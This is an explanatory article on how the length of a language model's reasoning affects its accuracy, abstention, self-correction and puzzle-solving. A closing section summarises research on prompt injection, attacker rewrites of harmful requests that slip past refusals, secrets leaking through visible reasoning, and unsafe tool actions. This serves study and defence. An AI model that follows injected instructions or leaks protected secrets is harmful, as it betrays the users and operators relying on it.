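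A search tool brings in new information, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to use it. With a search tool, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as its reasoning grew, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. When the same model answered the same questions without the tool, its accuracy did not change with nearly 20 times as much reasoning, and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

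### Questions that have no answer

Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the dog's owner asks a chatbot for the dose but doesn't say how much the dog weighs. The chatbot should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail, and others rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. A model succeeds if it declines to give a definite answer, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

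Researchers tested the effect of reasoning length by stopping the open model s1.1 at different points between 512 and 4,096 reasoning tokens. With more reasoning, the model became more accurate on questions that had answers. But it got no better at declining school mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed the context, and it got worse at declining another set of unanswerable word problems. A version of DeepSeek-R1 behaved the same way, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

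The paper's best-known figure, a 24% average drop in abstention, comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers trained them from. Most of the drop therefore probably reflects the training rather than the length of the reasoning.

Reasoning models often detect that a question lacks necessary information but answer it anyway. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. According to *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), reasoning models write two to four times as much on questions with a missing premise as on well-defined ones. They reread the question and guess what the user meant without committing to the conclusion that the question has no answer.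 *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training leads models to answer questions they should decline. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer. If declining gets no reward, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right gets more reward on average. A model trained this way will tend to answer, however long it reasons.

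Answering an unanswerable question is a much easier mistake to fix than a missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often with a prompt describing when not to answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues included a similar warning in their tests, but the reasoning models still recognised unanswerable questions less often than human volunteers. Tsvilodub's team then retrained four small models with a reward for stopping once their reasoning had established whether anything was missing from the question. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models remained about as good at answerable questions.

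### When the model checks its own work

A model with time left can check its answer, but only with the same knowledge that produced any mistake. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to answer questions and then revise their answers without outside feedback. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all questions.

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
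|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic conditions | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Mistral Large, logic conditions | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

In the logic test, the model must set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the list. Revision corrected 66% of the errors on average and made very few correct answers wrong. On the expert questions, checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 11% right, then changed more than three quarters of those correct answers when it revised them.

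A simple calculation shows how repeated checking can level off. Let a be the accuracy before revision, f the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

Suppose each round of revision corrects a fraction f of the wrong answers and makes a fraction s of the right answers wrong. If f and s stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches f/(f + s). For Haiku on the expert questions, f is about 0.12 and s about 0.77, so the limit is about 14%. Accuracy was already 13.5% after one revision. On the logic test s was zero, so the formula sets no limit below 100%, although the errors that survive the first revision are probably harder to correct.

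Averaged across all five models, revision helped on every benchmark, including the expert questions. In a varied set of reasoning tasks, it helped more on the tasks that other language models had rated as easy to check.

Reasoning models also check themselves without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They located every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer and looked at what followed. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used 17 to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

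These figures somewhat understate how much the models correct themselves, because a correct first answer leaves nothing to fix and the method doesn't count mistakes that a model caught before it reached any answer. But the models also directed their checking badly, doing more of it on easy problems than on hard ones.

The main difficulty often seems to be finding the mistake. *AhaPro* (2026), a study of how models change their minds while solving picture puzzles, cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning better after someone told them where the error was. A failed software test can provide similar help.

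### Details lost from an image

A model that reasons about a picture works from visual tokens, which are pieces of data that software produces from the image. If the conversion loses the number on a distant sign, the model can't recover it by thinking longer, just as it can't recover a fact it never learned. A tool that enlarges part of the original image could supply the missing detail.

The main measurements of persistent visual errors don't test reasoning length. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao and colleagues instead varied model size and image detail. They tracked accuracy on individual questions across each series of models, and nearly a third of these records showed low average accuracy and very little average improvement.

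Reasoning was a bigger problem than plain perception. The low-accuracy group contained 42.2% of the histories for questions labelled as reasoning, compared with 26.5% for those labelled as perception. When the researchers fitted error curves to particular skills, most of the floors for reading text and identifying objects were close to zero. The highest floor was 78%, for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images.

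Longer reasoning might help with some questions about satellite images. A model that detects every building in an image may still need several steps to work out how they relate, and larger models don't necessarily take those steps. To tell whether an error comes from perception or from too little reasoning, researchers would have to keep the model and the image fixed and vary only the amount of reasoning.

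### Did reasoning collapse on the Tower of Hanoi?

Some limits that looked fundamental came partly from the way researchers tested for them. The best-known dispute began when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses completely on puzzles above a certain size. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.

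Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight to ten disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When given the solution method, they still failed at about the same size.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models might be avoiding very long answers. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and almost all the programs worked. However, many programming textbooks include this solution, so a model can write it without carrying out thousands of moves. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials to draw firm conclusions.

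Hard output limits cannot explain the early failures. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. Even the 4,095 moves for twelve disks would fit. Lawsen conceded that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggested the models stopped because they misjudged how much they could write.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether answer length explains failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onward and often moving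 disks back and forth without progress.

Lawsen also objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, which invalidates the results for those puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there too. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat for three, but the Apple team tested those cases and counted every attempt as a failure. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

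Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on solvable ones. With three pairs and a boat that holds two, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but the model typically made its first illegal move by about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that such puzzles were rare in its training data.

### Small slips in long solutions

A sudden collapse can also result from a low, constant rate of mistakes. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any mistake ruins the result, a solution of T steps succeeds with probability p^T. At 99.9% reliability per step, a 1,000-step solution succeeds about 37% of the time. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

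| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% |

If a model has the same 99% chance of getting each move right, its accuracy on the whole Tower of Hanoi puzzle falls from 73% with five disks to almost nothing with nine. This is roughly what happened in the Apple experiment. It also fits the finding that giving the model the solution method didn't help, because a model that knows the method can still slip while carrying it out. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't help either, since the model still has to get all 255 moves right to solve an eight-disk puzzle.

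A constant error rate per move does not explain all of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but failed before move 50 with twelve. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, its success rate with eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero, so randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause of its mistakes. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) combines the formula for accumulated errors with the number of possible moves in a puzzle and how much of the position each move depends on.

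If slips are random, checking each step can remove most of them. If a program makes three independent attempts at each step, each 99.9% reliable, and takes the majority result, that result is wrong about three times in a million, and 1,000 steps succeed 99.7% of the time. Voting only on complete solutions would work much less well if few of them were free of errors. The slips might instead be systematic, in which case all three attempts would tend to fail together.

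In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how errors grow with the length of an argument. They gave models a random list of equalities among up to 144 variables, such as a = b and b = c, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. The depth of a question is the number of equalities in the shortest chain that connects the two variables.

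DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning was wrong 4.4% of the time at depth one, 58% at depth two and about 85% at depth three. The correct answer to all these questions is yes, so at depths two and three the model usually answered no. Taking a vote among repeated answers would make this systematic error worse. With reasoning, the highest error rate for 144 variables fell from over 90% to about 1%. An error that repeated sampling doesn't fix can therefore disappear when the model works through the steps.

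DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from about 0.04% on chains of three links to 0.78% on chains of seven, roughly doubling with each extra link. If the chance of a slip at each link were constant, the rate would have risen only to about 0.09%. This may be because the model has to find the right chain among many others, so a longer chain gives it more chances to follow a wrong one. R1 also made more mistakes when it answered ten questions about the same list in one conversation than when it answered only one.

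### Will stronger models have the same limits?

The effort curves for factual and unanswerable questions come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 respond to longer reasoning. The information limit applies to any model without a search tool. A newer model may have learned more facts and so start with higher accuracy, but it still can't infer an unconnected fact it never learned.

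No such theorem implies that the abstention curve must stay flat, and the retraining experiment suggests that developers can improve it. How well self-checking works will probably continue to depend on the task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model that Stav and colleagues used on the logic test, solved 97% of the problems at first and all of them after revision. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, its accuracy rose only from 84.0% to 85.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

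The puzzle size at which accuracy collapses has probably changed the most, because small improvements in reliability per move compound over a long solution. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability per move goes from solving 8% of eight-disk puzzles to solving 77%, with no extra reasoning time.

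## When does longer reasoning lower accuracy?

On some questions, accuracy falls as a language model reasons for longer. A model that would have answered correctly straight away gets the question wrong after thousands of tokens of reasoning. It may be distracted by irrelevant details, mistake an easy question for a famous hard one, or find the right answer and then reject it.

### Counting an apple and an orange

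In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to write questions on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One example begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds a friend's riddle that gives a "61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange", and ends "Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer is 2, and the percentage is irrelevant.

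The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the requested setup, they told a model to use exactly a certain number of tokens, up to 16,384, though OpenAI's models took a low, medium or high setting instead. They then averaged accuracy over all questions for each requested length or setting. In the natural setup, they asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning length. They drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the five ranks.

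The main counting test had 2,500 questions with one to five mathematical distractors each. In both setups, Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% right with little or no reasoning and 85 to 90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further in the natural setup. With five distractors, about 70% of its shortest answers were right, but only about 30% of its longest. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to 100%, perhaps partly because it wrote much less.

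One of Opus 4's mistakes shows how the distraction works. The question mentions a board game and a video game, probabilities of 13% and 61%, and a friend's opinion that the total is probably even and no more than 38. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it returned to 2 more than once but treated the exact percentages and the word "calculate" as signs that it had to use the numbers. It answered 26, because 13 × 2 is even and below 38.

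Only some distractions have this effect. When Gema and colleagues inserted fragments of Python code that suggested other ways of counting, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, but o3's improved as its requested effort rose, though it was still lower than Opus 4's. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by two percentage points at most. Distractors seem to lower accuracy the most when they look like material for a calculation.

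On four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, accuracy hardly changed with reasoning length, even though one of the sets includes irrelevant details. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, so accuracy could still decline at greater lengths.

### Famous puzzles with trivial questions

The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that in a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is 50.7%. In one of their questions, Gema and colleagues give this percentage for the people "in a room" and then ask how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. They wrote 812 such questions, based on several well-known paradoxes.

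The models often wrote that the problem resembled the paradox and then tried to apply the paradox's complicated solution. Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse the longer they were asked to reason.

In the requested setup, o3's accuracy rose with more distractors. The extra sentences apparently made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answered the question it was asked. Answering a familiar paradox instead of the actual question is a different mistake from distraction, because here the irrelevant sentences helped. For o3, this mistake also depended more on the framing than on the amount of reasoning, since its accuracy stayed fairly stable across natural reasoning lengths.

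### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from data about their daily lives. Study time is by far the best predictor in this dataset, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depended mostly on study time. As the model reasoned for longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predict little.

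One student studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4, reported 9 hours of physical activity, and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, its reasoning raised possible exhaustion and it predicted 6.7. With 16,384 tokens, it predicted 5.

Giving the models examples of 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely fixed the problem. The models could look for a similar student and start from that grade instead of reasoning from general ideas about sleep and stress. Only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning.

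The last task was a set of 200 logic puzzles. In the largest, eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, flower and so on, and the model must work out who stands where from dozens of clues. Filling in the whole grid takes about 6,400 tokens if the model makes no mistakes, well within the limit. In the natural setup, the model tended to work through the clues in order in its shortest solutions, while in its longest it tried one arrangement after another and kept reconsidering conclusions it had already reached.

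The table counts how many of the nine models got clearly better or worse with longer reasoning. The others showed no clear trend.

| Task | Requested length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 worse, 3 better | 7 worse |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 worse, 3 better | 2 worse |
| Grades, without examples | 4 worse, 1 better | 2 worse |
| Grades, with examples | 1 worse | 1 worse |
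| Logic puzzles | 4 better | 9 worse |

Across all five tasks, asking for longer reasoning led to 11 clear improvements in accuracy and 11 clear declines. When models chose how long to reason, longer reasoning was associated with 21 declines and no improvements.

### Does length cause mistakes, or do mistakes cause length?

A model that has trouble with a question may both write more and answer wrongly. Long answers would then contain more mistakes even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

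According to *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), hard questions need longer reasoning and also produce more mistakes, which makes simple comparisons of length and accuracy misleading. Gema and colleagues remove part of this problem by ranking the five answers within each question, but a model can still get stuck on one attempt at a question and not on another.

Suppose that on every question, a model has a 20% chance of getting stuck on each attempt. When it gets stuck, it writes about 5,000 tokens and is right 40% of the time. Otherwise, it writes about 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. The shortest of five attempts is almost never a stuck one, so the shortest answers are about 90% correct. At least one of the five gets stuck 67% of the time, so the longest answers are only about 56% correct. Accuracy in the natural setup would therefore drop by 34 points, even though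 cutting the stuck attempts short might not have corrected any of them.

The requested setup avoids this objection because the researchers decide which answers get the larger budget. Every question appears at every budget, and each budget's average includes the confused attempts. Asking for longer reasoning therefore caused Opus 4's drop in accuracy on the counting questions.

However, the wording of the request might cause some of the drop in accuracy. Telling a model to use thousands of tokens could suggest that a question is harder than it looks. Gema and colleagues partly tested this with a third setup, telling models they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on the counting questions with mathematical distractors.

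The objection looks much stronger for the logic puzzles. All nine models did worse when their answers naturally ran longer, but none clearly got worse when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Most of the long answers were probably attempts that had gone wrong early. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports the same idea from earlier work, that short answers came from a good start and long ones from a flawed start the model struggled to abandon.

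*Lost in the Noise* (2026), a later experiment with natural lengths, supports the role of distractors. It also ranked five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on two others. With misleading distractors in the text, longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model. Confusion could explain this too, but the distractors must then have caused the confusion.

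### Telling a model to wait

A more forceful way to lengthen reasoning is to stop the model from finishing. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this by repeatedly adding the word "Wait" to the reasoning of three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

The smallest of the three models, with 1.5 billion parameters, normally wrote 385 tokens on a school mathematics problem and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. Accuracy followed the same pattern for all three models on all three mathematics tests. Because the researchers extended every answer, the decline can't be explained by a model writing more on the attempts where it was confused.

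Ghosal and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to growing variance, or scatter, in a model's answers. They illustrate this with answers on a number line. The answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an answer's score follows a bell curve of width w around the correct value. If the average answer is a distance δ from the correct one, the expected score is

1/√(2πS) × exp(−δ²/(2S)), where S = σ² + w²

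The score is highest when S = δ². With δ = 3 and w = 1, it rises from 0.030 at σ = 1 to a peak of 0.081 at σ of about 2.8, then falls to 0.038 at σ = 10. More scatter at first brings some answers closer to the correct value, but as it grows, most answers land far away on either side. If the average answer is already correct, more scatter only lowers the score.

Ghosal and colleagues measured the scatter in answers by entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer. On the school problems, entropy rose from 0.23 at the normal length to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. They conclude that the early gains in accuracy are largely an illusion produced by randomness.

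That conclusion goes too far. Unlike the number line example, a mathematics problem gives no credit for a close answer, and random scatter around a wrong number seldom hits the right one. The smallest model also started with 82% of its answers correct, and extra scatter could only make some of those wrong. The first five points of improvement therefore probably include real corrections. The entropy figure is also hard to interpret. Accuracy was still above 70% at that length, so there were too few wrong answers to account for so much scatter. The measure probably also picks up differences in wording.

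The variance explanation fits the later decline better, but rising variance may be a symptom of failing reasoning rather than its cause. Hägele and colleagues, who split error into bias and variance, also divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half. Giving the model a larger reasoning budget lowered that share, but the effect was much smaller. So when a model reasons at length on its own, the length may be a sign of an erratic attempt rather than the cause of it.

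### Giving up a correct answer

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for cases in which a model reached the right answer and later gave a wrong one. They tested two models with 32 billion parameters, cutting off or extending the reasoning at every multiple of 500 tokens up to 16,000. On 60 competition problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On a separate set of mathematics problems, accuracy reached its maximum at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 7,500 for the hardest.

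In 54 of 80 reviewed cases where a right answer turned into a wrong one, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it found the correct total of 220, then reasoned that it might have double-counted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, the model tried a second valid method and made an error. In the other 10, the reasoning became repetitive and the answer changed without a clear reason.

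These examples show how a reversal happens, but the paper's figures for how often it happens are inconsistent. From 12,000 tokens onward, it lists 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, which would be a net loss of 55 correct answers. But the model had only about 33 of the 60 problems right at 12,000 tokens, and the reported drop of 0.9 percentage points is only about half a problem.

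Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) made a more careful count in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ghosal and colleagues had tested, and found 379 points at which it had a correct answer to a mathematics problem partway through its reasoning. They chose these points without looking at how the attempts ended, then let the model continue four times from each one.

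Continuing to reason lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval: 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points where reasoning was continued, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. The losses came mostly from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original attempt later failed, only 48% of the new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98% at the other points.

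Longer reasoning can also correct a mistake. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that an earlier step was wrong and giving a false answer. The model was right 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 94% of the time when it could keep reasoning, almost the same as without the false hint.

Zhou, Rong and Lin also found that many published curves exaggerate the harm because they show accuracy only for the attempts still running at each length. Suppose four attempts are running and three have the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, only one of the remaining two is right, so the accuracy on the curve drops from 75% to 50% although no answer has changed.

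The change in such a curve is the sum of the change in answers among attempts that keep running and the effect of other attempts leaving the group. The table gives both parts, in percentage points, between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Change in the curve | From changed answers | From attempts finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
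| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every model, the attempts that kept running got better on average. The curves fell because the attempts that finished early were mostly correct.

This doesn't account for the other experiments. Gema and colleagues' setup with requested budgets averages over all questions at every budget, and Ghosal and colleagues extended every answer, so no attempts drop out of the comparison. The results are consistent if it matters whether the model chooses when to stop. The small model seldom loses a correct answer before it chooses to stop, but it loses more when researchers keep it from stopping. On the same collection of mathematics problems, inserting "Wait" until the model had written about 16,000 tokens lowered its accuracy from 83.2% to 78.3%.

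### Stopping in time

Many programs try to end a model's reasoning once it has a good answer. Some prompt the model for a provisional answer at intervals and stop the reasoning when that answer no longer changes. Others monitor the model's confidence, or use a small network trained to detect from the model's internal activity when it is ready to answer.

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for stopping reasoning early, using five models and eight tests. No method was best on every model and test. Most failed most often by stopping before the model had a reliable answer. Methods that kept the full accuracy generally saved few tokens.

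One of the ten, PUMA, ends the reasoning when it starts to repeat itself and a check finds the answer stable. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which introduced PUMA, reports 26.2% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. However, in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, PUMA lowered accuracy on mathematics and science for all five models. For example, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 80.2% to 65.1% for Qwen3.5-4B.

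Researchers disagree about how much accuracy would improve if models always stopped reasoning at the best point. Zhou, Rong and Lin calculated that a stopping rule with access to the correct answers would gain only 1.8 points with their smaller model and 2.5 with the larger one, while saving 39% of the tokens. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that six open models finished between 5.6 and 13.4 points below their peak accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point in hindsight would raise gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on mathematics and science from 82.4% to 89.4%.

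The hindsight figure is too optimistic as a target. It counts a question as solved if stopping at any of twelve lengths gives the correct answer, so it includes lucky guesses, as coverage does. Even a model that guessed afresh among four options at each length would be right at least once 97% of the time. As in the self-correction tests, reconsidering is riskier when an answer is hard to check. After a correct early answer, gpt-oss-20b's later answers were wrong less than 1% of the time on competition mathematics, but 13% of the time on expert science questions.

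Length by itself is a poor guide to when a model should stop reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model nearly always or almost never got right. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the typical length of correct answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more repeated calculation and self-contradiction in wrong solutions than in correct ones of the same length. Its training method is therefore meant to discourage second-guessing that leads to wrong answers while keeping second-guessing that corrects them.

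A simpler option is to divide the tokens among several independent attempts. When Ghosal and colleagues tested the smallest model on school mathematics, using 16,000 tokens for one chain lowered accuracy by about 12 points, while splitting the same budget among attempts and taking a majority vote raised it by about 10. But a vote would not help if a distraction misled most of the attempts in the same way.

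### Newer models

When newer models are tested at different effort levels, their accuracy mostly stays flat or rises slightly with more effort. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models chose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% at its lowest effort and 94.6% at its highest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 94.6% to 94.9%. On the difficult visual questions in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), spending 31 times as much on each question made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5's accuracy.

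Neither test uses misleading numbers or disguised paradoxes, so these results don't show whether newer models have overcome the failures that Gema and colleagues found in 2025. Repeating the counting test on newer models would be inexpensive. The new test should use requested reasoning budgets. It should also use new distractors, because later models may have trained on the ones Gema and colleagues published.

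## Does more thinking make an AI system safer?

An irrelevant percentage in a question can lead a model that reasons at length to miscount two pieces of fruit, and an attacker can write misleading text deliberately. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to try to make the model follow them instead of the user's. Other attackers try to get the model's help with something its developer forbids. Longer reasoning gives a model more time to detect an attack, but the reasoning can also lead it to comply.

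### OpenAI's experiments

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of reasoning. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. In one group of tests, the attacker controlled a marked section of the prompt, and the model had to ignore that section and solve a mathematics problem. Depending on the test, the attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

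For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. It also fell to zero in most tests where the model read a web page with planted instructions. In some of the mathematics tests, however, the success rate rose before it fell. With very little reasoning, the model apparently couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction to multiply by seven, so the attack failed.

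Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful attacks at each level, then tried those attacks at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

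Reasoning roughly doubled the work needed for a new attack. Nearly all the benefit against existing attacks came by level 3, and about one in five of those attacks still worked at the highest level.

More reasoning helped little when the rules were unclear. Zaremba and colleagues had a second language model rewrite requests for harmful help, with up to 25 tries at each. The second model usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the defending model reasoned. Its rewrites often removed the obvious bad intent, so a helpful answer no longer clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the defending model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't close a loophole in it.

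Attackers who could alter the model's numerical inputs directly, which ordinary users can't do, also succeeded almost every time when nothing limited the changes. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks worked more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of typical length. The model had probably got stuck in those long cases, so the result doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures.

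### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models, fixing the reasoning at lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%, and protected a secret in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to prompts that explicitly told the model what to ignore or protect. Reasoning length hardly changed how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate, for example, stayed at around 70%.

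These figures count only what appeared in the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead, the trend reversed. The share of injection tests in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to under 20%. They give a simple explanation. If each token has at least a chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that L tokens reveal something is at least

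1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The harm from unsafe text in a model's reasoning depends on the attack. A secret leaks as soon as the attacker can read it in the reasoning, but an injected instruction does no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning therefore solves much of the problem, unless the model can take actions while it reasons. In a test with simulated tools, a Phi-4 reasoning model avoided every unsafe action with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of them with 8,000.

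### Results from 2026

Newer experiments on prompt injection mostly find small effects, with one large exception. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to attack a series of OpenAI models, then tested it against GPT-5.6 Terra at different effort levels. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises Anthropic's figures for models that operate a computer. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) compared Qwen-Flash with thinking on and off. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

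| Model and test | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one attempt | 19.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, ten attempts | 48.4% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Qwen-Flash, banking tasks | 33.3% | 66.0% |

Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the choice of model affected resistance to prompt injection far more than the amount of reasoning did. Mythos Preview was about 40 times as resistant as Opus 4.6. Thinking made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable in nearly every test, probably because it became better at carrying out the injected task but no better at recognising the attack, as with o1 at the lowest reasoning levels.

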